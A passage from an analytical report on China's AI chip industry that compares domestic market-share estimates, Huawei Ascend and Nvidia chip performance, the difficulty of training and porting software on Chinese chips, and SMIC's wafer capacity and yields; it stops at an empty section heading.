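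The estimate's main weakness is that it assumes Huawei and Cambricon earn the same per chip. Huawei sells complete servers and clusters, which would raise its revenue per chip, but it may also ship more of its older and cheaper models. It also uses some of its chips in its own cloud business, where they bring in no direct sales revenue. If Huawei's revenue per chip was between a third lower and half higher than Cambricon's, the half-year total would be between 23 and 51 billion yuan. Even 23 billion yuan is more than Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and Biren earned together.

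Peddie reports that Cambricon aimed to ship 500,000 AI chips in 2026. At 60,000 yuan each, they would bring in 30 billion yuan, more than twice the share plan's target of 13.5 billion yuan for the year. That target corresponds to about 225,000 chips, so unless Cambricon's average price has dropped a long way, it will ship fewer than half as many chips as it had hoped.

### Estimates of the domestic share

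Estimates of the share of China's AI chip purchases that Chinese companies supply range from 30% to almost 80% for 2026. The estimates differ in what they count and which chips they include.

| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Chinese suppliers | Foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, cited by Peddie | 2025 | Units | 41% | 59% |
| IDC, cited by Zhang | First half of 2026 | Units | 47% to 66% | At least 34% (Nvidia) |
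| TrendForce, cited by Deng in June 2026 | 2025 | AI server market | 66% | 34% |
| TrendForce, cited by Deng in June 2026 | 2026 (forecast) | AI server market | 79% | 21% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Gao in July 2026 | Mid-2026 | Money (60 executives' budgets) | 30% | 70% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Gao in July 2026 | Following 12 months (expected) | Money (60 executives' budgets) | 46% | 54% |

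The range for IDC's 2026 figure comes from adding up the shares of the companies it names. Huawei had 28%, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, for a total of 47%. Nvidia had 34%, and smaller Chinese and foreign suppliers shared the remaining 19%.

Even for 2025, TrendForce's estimate of the Chinese share, 66%, is 25 percentage points higher than IDC's, probably because TrendForce leaves out more of the weaker chips. It forecasts that shipments of high-end AI chips in China will rise 83% to five million in 2026, according to Zhang, which implies about 2.7 million in 2025. IDC's figures imply about four million chips of all kinds that year. If the 1.65 million Chinese chips in IDC's count were all high-end, they would make up 60% of TrendForce's total, fairly close to its 66%. Chips that internet companies design for themselves can't explain the difference,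 because both firms count them. TrendForce put them at 20% of the market in 2025 and expects 23% in 2026, according to Deng, and IDC's count includes T-Head and Kunlunxin.

This also affects how to interpret Nvidia's share. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier. They can't have been mainly licensed H200s, because almost none had arrived by July, and Beijing had effectively blocked the H20 the previous summer. The count probably includes weaker cards, older stock that server makers were still installing and perhaps some chips from unofficial sellers. It therefore doesn't show that Nvidia was still legally supplying a third of China's most powerful AI chips.

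IDC counted about two million AI chips sold in China in the first half of 2026, no more than in an average half of 2025. Chinese suppliers increased their unit sales largely by replacing Nvidia chips. Their revenue could rise faster than their unit sales if they sold more expensive products.

Chinese companies have a smaller share of the market by value than by units because Nvidia's better chips cost more. The Chinese research group Dadao Times Think Tank valued the global AI chip market at 1.39 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Zhang, and estimated that China accounted for 6% of supply and 20% to 30% of demand. That would put Chinese suppliers' sales at about 83 billion yuan and Chinese demand at 280 to 420 billion, giving domestic suppliers 20% to 30% of the Chinese market by value. The demand estimate is very rough and may include chips that Chinese companies wanted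 but couldn't buy. The sales figure is more credible, since multiplying IDC's unit count for Chinese suppliers by Cambricon's revenue per chip gives 56 to 79 billion yuan.

None of these estimates measures computing power. If Nvidia's chips do more work on average than Chinese ones, the domestic share of computing power is lower than the share of units. Peddie also mentions a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share could eventually fall to about 8%.

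### The survey of buyers' budgets

In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey released on 7 July 2026, 60 executives said they planned to raise the domestic share of their AI chip budgets from 30% to 46% over 12 months. The survey is useful because it covers buyers' spending plans, while most estimates count suppliers' shipments. Many respondents were also evaluating chips from Hygon and Cambricon, according to Gao.

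How much more money Chinese designers would receive depends on the companies' total budgets as well as the change in share. If budgets stayed the same, spending on domestic chips would rise by 53%. If budgets grew by 30%, spending on domestic chips would double and spending on foreign chips would stay about the same, so Nvidia might not lose any revenue from these companies. Budgets may well be growing, since 80% of the executives said their infrastructure spending was over budget for the year.

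With only 60 answers, the average has a margin of error of about eight points either way if respondents' domestic shares typically differ from it by 30 points. The planned increase of 16 points is probably too large to be due to chance alone, particularly since the same people answered both questions, but plans can change when chips arrive late or prove hard to program.

A more serious limitation is that the survey does not focus on the big internet companies. ByteDance alone could change the national average more than dozens of banks and retailers. The survey is therefore better evidence of how far domestic chips have spread into ordinary businesses than of their overall share in China.

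### Dependence on a few customers

According to Peddie, Cambricon's five largest customers provided 94% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, and ByteDance alone apparently provided about 80%. Caixin reported that ByteDance had ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips in advance. At 60,000 yuan each, the order would be worth 12 billion yuan, almost all of Cambricon's revenue target for 2026.

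Cambricon hasn't disclosed whether it has become less dependent on one buyer since then. Chi reported that it has been working with more financial and internet companies, and Peddie expects Alibaba to become a significant customer. But if ByteDance still accounts for 80% of sales and cuts its orders in half, Cambricon would lose 40% of its revenue. Something similar happened when Huawei stopped buying from Cambricon and began designing its own AI chips.

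ByteDance also has alternatives, including Iluvatar CoreX's chips and the Nvidia graphics cards it has on order. Even if it keeps buying from Cambricon, it can use these alternatives to bargain for lower prices. For now the chip shortage protects Cambricon, because a buyer that needs every chip it can get has little reason to drop a supplier.

Caixin Global warns that a sudden slowdown in demand or faster product cycles could force the designers to write down their growing inventories. Relying on one customer probably adds to this risk, since a single delayed data centre could leave a designer with chips it has to sell at a loss.

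### The scale of Nvidia

Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Cambricon's was about $530 million in the July–September quarter, less than 0.5% of Nvidia's. Cambricon, Hygon, Moore Threads and MetaX together earned about 12.5 billion yuan ($1.9 billion) in those months, including revenue from Hygon's CPUs. Nvidia earned more than that, $2.4 billion, from licensed chips in China in a quarter when Beijing let only a small number of them into the mainland.

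Nvidia's greater size lets it spend more than Cambricon on its next chips. Cambricon spent 1.2 billion yuan, about $180 million, on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, according to Peddie. At its October pace, Nvidia takes in that much in less than four hours. Cambricon's target of 100 billion yuan over three years, about $15 billion, is what Nvidia now takes in every 12 days.

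## How well do Chinese chips do the work of an H200?

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, has a little over half the H200's arithmetic speed and about five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. It is therefore a much better substitute for the H200 in inference than in training. Chinese companies did train several large models on domestic chips in 2026, but this took a lot of extra engineering. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in November that the H200 had capabilities Chinese chips had yet to match.

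### The chips on paper

Most of the figures below are the makers' own claims. The arithmetic speeds are for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and are theoretical peaks that real work never reaches. Those for Huawei's 950 chips come from Lockwood's *Ascend 910*, a set of technical notes that draws on the company's white papers. TrendForce reported the speed of the older 910C, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* lists its memory and links. The figures for the Hygon chip come from the *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an image model trained on it.

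| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB a second) | Links, both directions (GB a second) | Power (watts) | Available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 400 | Early 2024 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 | Mid-2024 |
| Nvidia B300 (Blackwell) | 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | Up to 1,400 | Late 2025 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | About 800 | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | – | Early 2025 |
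| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 486 | 128 | 1.6 | 2,000 | Under 600 (smaller version) | Early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 or 96 | 4.0 | 2,000 | About 1,560 (share of a full cabinet) | Late 2026 |
| Hygon K100 AI | 196 | 64 | 0.9 | 128 | – | In use by mid-2026 |

Huawei's new 950 chips are slower than the 910C at 16-bit arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI attributes this to Huawei shrinking the two pieces of silicon that do the calculating from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. But the new chips can also calculate in shorter 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats, which many newer models use. At 8 bits the 950DT reaches 1,034 trillion operations a second, but the H200 also doubles its speed, to about 1,980 trillion.

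The gap with Nvidia's current chips is much wider. A B300 is about four times as fast as a 950DT in 16-bit arithmetic and nearly seven times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic, and it has twice the memory bandwidth. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides more than three times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

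The 950PR has more than three times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 40% of its memory bandwidth, so which chip is better depends on the job. TrendForce cites a report that the 950PR generates images and other media up to 60% faster than the H20, and that a card built on it uses about 1.5 times as much power.

Cambricon isn't in the table because it discloses much less about its main chip, the Siyuan 590. The company earns roughly $8,900 per chip, a third of the H200's reported price of $27,000. Buyers evidently value the Siyuan far less, though a low price can reflect difficult software as well as slower hardware.

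Another Chinese designer, Iluvatar CoreX, has published benchmarks in which its Tiangai 300 outperforms the H200 on selected metrics, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026). The company chose the metrics, so the results are weak evidence of how the chips compare in general.

Huawei's next chip may catch up with the H200. The Ascend 960DT, due in the first quarter of 2027, will have 288 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 9.6 TB a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That would be twice the H200's. In its 2025 roadmap, Huawei also promised an 8-bit speed of about 2,000 trillion operations a second for this generation, which would match the H200's speed roughly three years after the H200 was released. Nvidia's Rubin chips, however, have a bandwidth of 22 TB a second.

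### Why memory bandwidth limits inference

A chip reads every parameter for each token, so its memory bandwidth limits its speed. The earlier model has 70 billion one-byte parameters, which take up about 70 GB. The H200 can read 4,800 GB a second, so it can give a single user at most 4,800 ÷ 70, or about 69 tokens a second. The 950DT can read 4,000 GB a second, which limits it to about 57.

Because its memory is slower, the 950PR could generate only 23 tokens a second. The 910C could reach 46 in theory, but its memory is split into two halves. *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on running physics simulations on Huawei's two-part Ascend 910 package, reports that each part has 64 GB and half of the total bandwidth. The 70 GB model doesn't fit in one half, so software has to divide it between the two parts and keep both equally busy.

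Serving many users at once changes the comparison, because each reading of the parameters serves all of them. But the chip also has to read each conversation's stored data, the KV cache, which grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose each conversation takes up 1 GB and the operator fits as many as possible in memory.

| | H200 (141 GB) | 950DT (144 GB) | 950DT (96 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
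| Upper limit for one user (tokens a second) | 69 | 57 | 57 |
| Conversations that fit beside the model | 71 | 74 | 26 |
| Time to read the full memory (milliseconds) | 29 | 36 | 24 |
| Upper limit for all users together (tokens a second) | 2,420 | 2,060 | 1,080 |

The 950DT reaches 85% of the H200's total output with 144 GB of memory but only 45% with 96 GB, because it serves fewer users each time it reads the parameters. Huawei lists the 96 GB version in the specifications of its 950DT cabinets.

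If conversations are very short and there are enough users, arithmetic speed limits output instead of memory. This happens at about 200 users on the H200 and about 130 on the 950DT, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at full speed. Once both chips are past that point, the 950DT could produce little more than half as many tokens as the H200. A buyer's choice of chip therefore depends on how long its users' conversations are and how fast they expect answers.

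Processing a user's prompt is also mostly arithmetic. In this stage, called prefill, the chip can work on all the prompt's tokens together. It then produces the answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decoding and training. Both use the same processor, but the 950PR has cheaper, slower memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei divided the range this way because it couldn't get enough HBM for all its chips.

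### Large models in everyday use

The Chinese company MiniMax released its M4 model on 4 December 2026. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. According to 东方财富网's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026), a system of 950DT chips running M4 produced 1,589 tokens a second per chip while giving each user 100 tokens a second, or about 16 users per chip. At one byte per parameter, holding the model would take at least 29 chips with 96 GB of memory each.

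Reports disagree about how M4 on the Huawei chip compares with rival models on Nvidia chips. 东方财富网 says M4 produces three times as much output per chip as Kimi K3.1, another Chinese model, does on Nvidia's GB300, which combines B300 chips with an Nvidia CPU. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports only that M4 on the Huawei chip matches rival models on the GB300.

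Neither version compares the chips fairly, because the models are different. MiniMax designed M4 to need little memory traffic. Chi and Xu (2026) report in *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* that M4's attention mechanism, the part of a model that looks back at earlier text, uses only about 0.2% of the data. Downing adds that M4 moves conversation data from HBM to solid-state drives. M4 would presumably run faster on a GB300 too, since that chip has about eight times the arithmetic speed and twice the memory. Still, Huawei's customers can now serve a very large model at a useful speed.

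MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said efficiency had improved 55-fold in two months but gave M4 a score of 50 out of 100, which he blamed on limited computing power. The model also runs on systems built with Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 chip. According to Chi, Cambricon says it has adapted its chips to the main Chinese open models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi.

Domestic inference has advanced a lot since September 2025, when *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reported that DeepSeek still served most of its tokens on Western hardware. But an announcement that a chip supports a model shows only that the model runs on it. A company choosing between chips also needs to know how fast each chip serves each user, how many users it can serve and how much power it uses, and few announcements give all of these.

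### Why training is harder

Chips training a model all have to exchange results at every step, so a single slow chip can hold up thousands of others. In inference, by contrast, a group of chips can serve its own users without waiting for the rest of the data centre.

Failures are also more disruptive during training than during inference. If each chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 8,192 chips will have a failure about every five hours. The operator must then replace or bypass the faulty chip and restart training from the last saved copy of the model. A failure during inference usually interrupts only the users on one group of chips, and the operator can send their requests elsewhere.

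Engineers measure how well a training run uses its chips by dividing the useful arithmetic it performs by the chips' theoretical maximum. This is called model FLOPs utilisation, or utilisation for short. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40% and looking for faults if utilisation is below 30%. It also warns that utilisation tends to fall as models grow, because the chips spend more time communicating and waiting for each other.

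The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. *SLAI T-Rex*, the institute's July 2026 paper, reports that communication took up 52% of the chips' measured working time in the initial set-up. Almost half of the communication time went on combining results from chips that shared a layer or processed different batches of text, and more than a third went on passing data between chips that held successive layers.

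The institute got almost three times as much useful work from the same chips, raising utilisation from 11.7% to 34.2%, by changing how it divided the model, overlapping communication with calculation and rewriting slow routines. A less experienced customer could miss out on much of the performance that Huawei's hardware can offer.

A utilisation of 34% is decent even by the standards of Nvidia chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a training run on B300s, or 18% after counting the time the system took to get back up to speed after restarts. But a B300 at 21% does about 470 trillion operations a second, while a 910C at 34% does about 270 trillion. A slower chip is easier to keep busy because it needs less data each second, and the two runs involved different models.

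### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for slower chips by connecting many of them with fast links. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks into one system with about the arithmetic speed of 310 H200s. At 16-bit precision, it is nearly twice as fast as Nvidia's comparable Blackwell system, a rack of 72 B300s, but needs more than five times as many chips. According to Lockwood's notes, the Huawei system costs $8.2 million, or about $21,000 per chip, and Huawei claims to have installed more than 1,000 of them by September 2026.

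The newer Atlas 950 system uses 950DT chips in liquid-cooled cabinets of 64. Huawei lists systems of up to 1,024 chips on its product page and has published plans for systems of up to 8,192. A cabinet performs 31.1 thousand trillion 16-bit operations a second and uses about 100 kilowatts, including its CPUs and other equipment. Sixteen cabinets, with 1,024 chips, would match about 500 H200s in arithmetic speed.

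Those 16 cabinets would need about 1.6 megawatts. Nvidia's eight-chip H200 server uses up to about 10 kilowatts, so 63 of them, with 504 chips, would need about 640 kilowatts. Huawei's system thus needs 2.5 times as much power as the H200s for the same arithmetic, and almost four times as much as B300s, which use roughly 140 kilowatts per rack. The gap with the H200 is smaller for memory, with Huawei's system needing about 1.5 times the power for the same total bandwidth.

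The extra electricity costs little compared with the chips. The difference of about one megawatt is 8,400 megawatt-hours a year, which would cost about $670,000 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The 1,024 chips would cost more than $20 million at the price Epoch AI assumes. For most Chinese buyers, the harder problem is probably finding a site with enough power and cooling, especially if they want tens of thousands of chips.

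Larger systems also need more networking equipment, and each additional part can fail. Huawei says its next system, with 4,096 chips, would need 48,000 conventional optical modules, which turn electrical signals into light for long cables. It plans to use 5,500 units of its own design instead.

Epoch AI reports that every chip in the CloudMatrix 384 can send data to any other at full speed. But in the planned 8,192-chip system, data travelling between distant chips has to pass through several layers of shared switches, where congestion can delay it. Software therefore has to assign tasks that exchange a lot of data to chips that are close together. Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge how well the network performs when all the chips communicate at once.

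Large groups of linked chips are most useful for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip holds only a small part of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and M4 are both mixture-of-experts models.

A test by Nvidia suggests how much this design matters. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026) reports that Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system produced 15 times as many tokens per megawatt on DeepSeek-V4-Pro as an eight-chip H200 server. A B300 has only 2.3 times the H200's 16-bit speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth, so most of the improvement must come from shorter number formats, faster links between more chips and better software. Nvidia wants to sell the newer system and may have chosen a favourable test. Still, an H200 server links only eight chips at full speed, so Huawei's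 larger systems may compete better with it on very big models than single-chip comparisons suggest.

Buyers had only just begun to receive the 950DT by December 2026. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to Chinese customers on 30 September and planned to offer it abroad from 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The first data-centre cluster built with the 950DT, a 1 billion yuan ($150 million) project for foreign customers, began operating in mid-November, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Most of the evidence on training therefore comes from the older 910C.

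### Moving code from CUDA

A company that moves a model from Nvidia to Huawei chips doesn't usually have to rewrite all of it. Most developers build models in PyTorch, an open-source framework, from standard operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. On an Nvidia chip, PyTorch passes each operation to a CUDA routine. On a Huawei Ascend chip, an add-on called torch_npu passes it to a routine in CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026). Another Huawei library handles communication between chips.

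When a new model contains an operation that CANN doesn't handle well, engineers write the routine in AscendC, Huawei's version of the programming language C++. Each core of an Ascend chip has one unit for multiplying tables of numbers and two vector units for simpler operations on rows of numbers. The vector units can use only data that the program has moved into a small local store, typically 192 kilobytes, according to *ENEC* (2026). Engineers have to cut the data into pieces that fit, assign the work to the right units and schedule the transfers so that no unit sits idle.

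DeepSeek-V4-Pro's sparse attention shows why this can be difficult. To save work, the model looks back at small, selected pieces of earlier text instead of all of it. *SLAI T-Rex* found that on the 910C, the sparse attention routines took about a quarter of the time not spent on communication, while the calculating units sat mostly idle, waiting for scattered data. Ordinary matrix multiplication kept its units more than 90% busy. The institute built an AI agent to help tune the slow routines, which may eventually make this kind of work less laborious.

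Some errors on Chinese chips are harder to notice than slow code. The JuZhou 1.0 team, which trained its image model on Hygon chips, found that several operations gave slightly unexpected results or couldn't calculate the corrections needed for training. The team and engineers from Sugon, the hardware supplier, patched the operations and then checked the entire training calculation. Hygon's software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, which gave them a more familiar starting point.

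Companies also need to move the software that serves finished models to users. vLLM, a popular open-source option, groups requests and manages the memory for each conversation. Huawei's version replaces large parts of the original code, and *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* describes its features as only partly equal to those of the CUDA version, so operators may have to wait for features that Nvidia users already have.

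Cambricon has separate software, called NeuWare, and its own language for writing routines, BANG C. Code tuned for Huawei's cores won't run on Cambricon's, so a company that wants to use both suppliers has to do much of this work twice. Smaller buyers can avoid some of it by choosing models that the chip designers have already adapted.

Huawei is trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA* credits some of the chip's appeal to CANN Next, software that imitates Nvidia's CUDA. The 950 hardware also supports a programming style closer to CUDA's and can fetch data in blocks of 128 bytes instead of 512. The older design reads 512 bytes even when a program needs only 128, so the smaller blocks should help with sparse attention, which reads scattered pieces of data.

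### Models trained on Chinese chips

When developers say a model was "trained on Chinese chips", they may mean pretraining or post-training. Pretraining builds a model from scratch and normally takes most of the computing power. Post-training adjusts an existing model, often with much less data.

| Model | Work on Chinese chips | Chips | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R2 | Pretraining attempt | Huawei Ascend | No completed run; DeepSeek returned to Nvidia |
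| China Telecom Xing 4 (285 billion parameters) | Pretraining | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Released in preview |
| Meituan LongCat-2.0 (1.6 trillion parameters) | Full training | Huawei chips | Strong coding results |
| JuZhou 1.0 (images) | Full training | 224 Hygon K100 AIs | Stable after repairs to software |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Post-training | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | 34% utilisation |
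| MiniMax M4 (2.74 trillion parameters) | Inference | Ascend 950DT and Zhenwu M890 systems | 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT |

DeepSeek's attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips is the best-known failure. Epoch AI reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that using Huawei's hardware had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

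China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, has documented the clearest success. Its paper *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) reports that it pretrained a 285-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. The model uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the computation required. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, they could process ten trillion tokens in about six days.

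China Telecom designed its model around the weaknesses of Huawei's 910C. The chip multiplies large tables of numbers well, but has less capacity for the smaller operations between multiplications and limited memory bandwidth. China Telecom therefore chose 45 wide layers over 60 narrower ones, which raised training speed by about 10%. It gained another 16% by no longer dividing the layers among successive groups of chips, which leaves some chips waiting for others. Nvidia customers might make similar choices, though they have more performance to spare.

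China Telecom had released the Xing4.1-Preview model for anyone to download but had published no benchmark scores by 29 November, according to *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026). The project shows that 8,192 Huawei chips can work together on pretraining, but it is not yet clear whether the resulting model can compete with models trained on Nvidia hardware.

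LongCat-2.0, from the food-delivery company Meituan, is better evidence on quality. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks* that Meituan built the 1.6-trillion-parameter model without any Nvidia hardware. LongCat-2.0 shows that domestic chips can produce a capable large model, though beating an older Google model on some coding tests doesn't make it as good as the best American models of late 2026.

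The post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro was a smaller job. It used about 1,000 chips, according to the Shenzhen government, cited by James (2026) in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The Chinese technology site 快科技 reported more than 1,500 training steps without a numerical failure, at a final speed of 27 seconds a step, in *新突破！国产算力成功完成万亿级大模型全参数训练* (2026). At that speed, 1,500 steps take about 11 hours, which is far too short to show how often a cluster would break down in a pretraining run lasting weeks or months.

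The work raised the model's average score on tests of its intended use, operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), from 70% to 77%. A company could adapt an existing open model to its own business in the same way, with far fewer chips than pretraining requires.

In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training. Later that month, *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) reported that a growing number of Chinese labs were trying to move earlier stages of training onto domestic chips. The results from Meituan and China Telecom suggest that companies with enough engineers and chips can now do the hardest of these stages on domestic hardware. But according to Epoch AI, Chinese labs still use Nvidia hardware when they can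 get it.

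## Can China make enough chips to replace Nvidia's?

China cannot yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. In 2026 Chinese companies will probably make AI chips with the combined arithmetic speed of about 1.1 million H200s. Chinese buyers had ordered more than two million H200s in addition to the domestic chips they were already using. The scarcest input is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which China has only begun to make. Capacity on SMIC's advanced production lines may be nearly as scarce, but published estimates of that capacity differ by a factor of three.

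### Advanced wafers

An AI chip starts as one or more dies, the pieces of silicon that a foundry cuts from a finished wafer. Chinese designers need a 7-nanometre-class process or better to make competitive dies. (The number names a manufacturing generation and doesn't measure any part of the chip.) SMIC makes nearly all of these dies in China, and *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate problem than chip design.

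In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of the year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative. But in February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's total output of advanced wafers at fewer than 20,000, presumably a month, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Nikkei's figure may count wafers produced, while SemiAnalysis estimated what the installed machines could produce.

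SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices (James, 2026, *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*). That figure is little guide to its AI chip output, because SMIC mostly makes older kinds of chips. At the end of 2025, its total capacity was 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month, according to TrendForce. That is equivalent to about 470,000 of the 12-inch wafers used for AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC's advanced lines make up 10% of this capacity, while Nikkei estimates at most 4%.

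China is trying to add capacity quickly. Nikkei's sources said the country aimed to reach 100,000 advanced wafers within one to two years. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry group, can reportedly make 7-nanometre-class chips too, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Huawei is also building its own factories and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, according to Patel and colleagues.

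SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said on 13 November 2026 that the industry expected a severe shortage of capacity in 2027 that would last until the middle or second half of 2028 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Computing chips might stay scarce even after that.

### Why so many dies fail

A foundry prints circuits by projecting patterns of light onto a wafer, and shorter wavelengths produce finer lines. TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines for its finest patterns. Export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses deep ultraviolet machines, whose light has a wavelength about 14 times as long. SMIC splits each fine pattern into several coarser ones and prints them in turn on the same layer. Each extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of ruining a die, because the patterns must line up to within a few nanometres.

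Chinese equipment makers can't yet fill this gap. Ma reported that Shanghai Micro Electronics exhibited a model of its next lithography platform in November, but it is a "dry" machine. SMIC's 7-nanometre work depends on immersion machines, which sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. According to Patel and colleagues, SMIC could still buy some suitable immersion machines from the Dutch company ASML as of September 2025.

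Published yields for SMIC's advanced processes range from about 20% to about 50%. The lowest figure comes from Bloomberg, which reported in late 2025 that roughly 20% of Cambricon's largest dies were usable. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* explains that the other 80% includes dies that work but miss their speed or voltage targets. Cambricon might be able to sell some of those as weaker products.

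3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* attributes a more optimistic scenario to SemiAnalysis. In that scenario, half of SMIC's advanced capacity would produce more than five million Ascend dies in the last quarter of 2026, with a yield below 50%. These figures are inconsistent, because half of 60,000 wafers a month is 90,000 a quarter, which at 50% yield would give about 3.6 million dies of the size Huawei used in 2025.

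Before SMIC began full production on its 5-nanometre process, a Korean press report copied on the forum SemiWiki predicted a yield of around 30% and a price 50% above TSMC's.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because yield depends on the size of the die. If defects land at random, the share of dies without any is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70%. The same defect density, about 0.26 per square centimetre, would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies without defects. The yield would be 18% for the dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, which are about 665 square millimetres, and 35% for those in the newer Ascend 950, which are about 400.

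### How many chips a wafer gives

A 12-inch wafer has room for about 80 complete dies for the 910C or 143 for the 950, and each finished chip needs two dies. The costs below assume a round $10,000 per wafer for illustration and leave out memory, packaging and testing.

| Chip and yield | Working dies per wafer | Chips per wafer | Silicon cost per chip | Chips a year from 10,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
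| Ascend 910C at 20% | 16 | 8 | $1,250 | 960,000 |
| Ascend 910C at 50% | 40 | 20 | $500 | 2.4 million |
| Ascend 950 at 20% | 29 | 14 | $700 | 1.7 million |
| Ascend 950 at 50% | 72 | 36 | $280 | 4.3 million |

Low yield is a much bigger problem for output than for cost. Even at a 20% yield, the silicon in an Ascend 950DT would cost $700, while Epoch AI assumes the chip sells for about $20,000. But at that yield, SMIC would need two and a half times as many wafers as at 50% to make the same number of chips, and it can't easily supply the extra wafers.

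Huawei gained more computing power per wafer by choosing smaller dies. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, a wafer gives about seven 910Cs or 25 Ascend 950s. Each 950 is slower at 16-bit arithmetic, but a wafer of 950s still provides about 2.4 times as much 16-bit computing power as a wafer of 910Cs.

Whether wafers limit Chinese output depends on which capacity estimate is right. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which would take about 3,500 wafers a month at a 35% yield or 6,200 at 20%. Cambricon plans to make 500,000 chips. If its dies are as large as those in Huawei's 910C and its yield is 20%, it would need another 2,600 wafers a month with one die per chip or 5,200 with two. Together the two companies would need at most 11,400 wafers a month, which is less than a fifth of the capacity SemiAnalysis expected for 2026 but more than half of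 Nikkei's figure.

Phone chips are made on the same production lines as AI chips. Making 30 million phone chips a year would take about 7,800 wafers a month, at the chip size and yield in Epoch AI's example. Patel and colleagues argued that Huawei could make fewer phone chips to free capacity for AI chips, since other Chinese phone makers can still get theirs from TSMC. Huawei would then lose phone sales.

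### Dies from Taiwan

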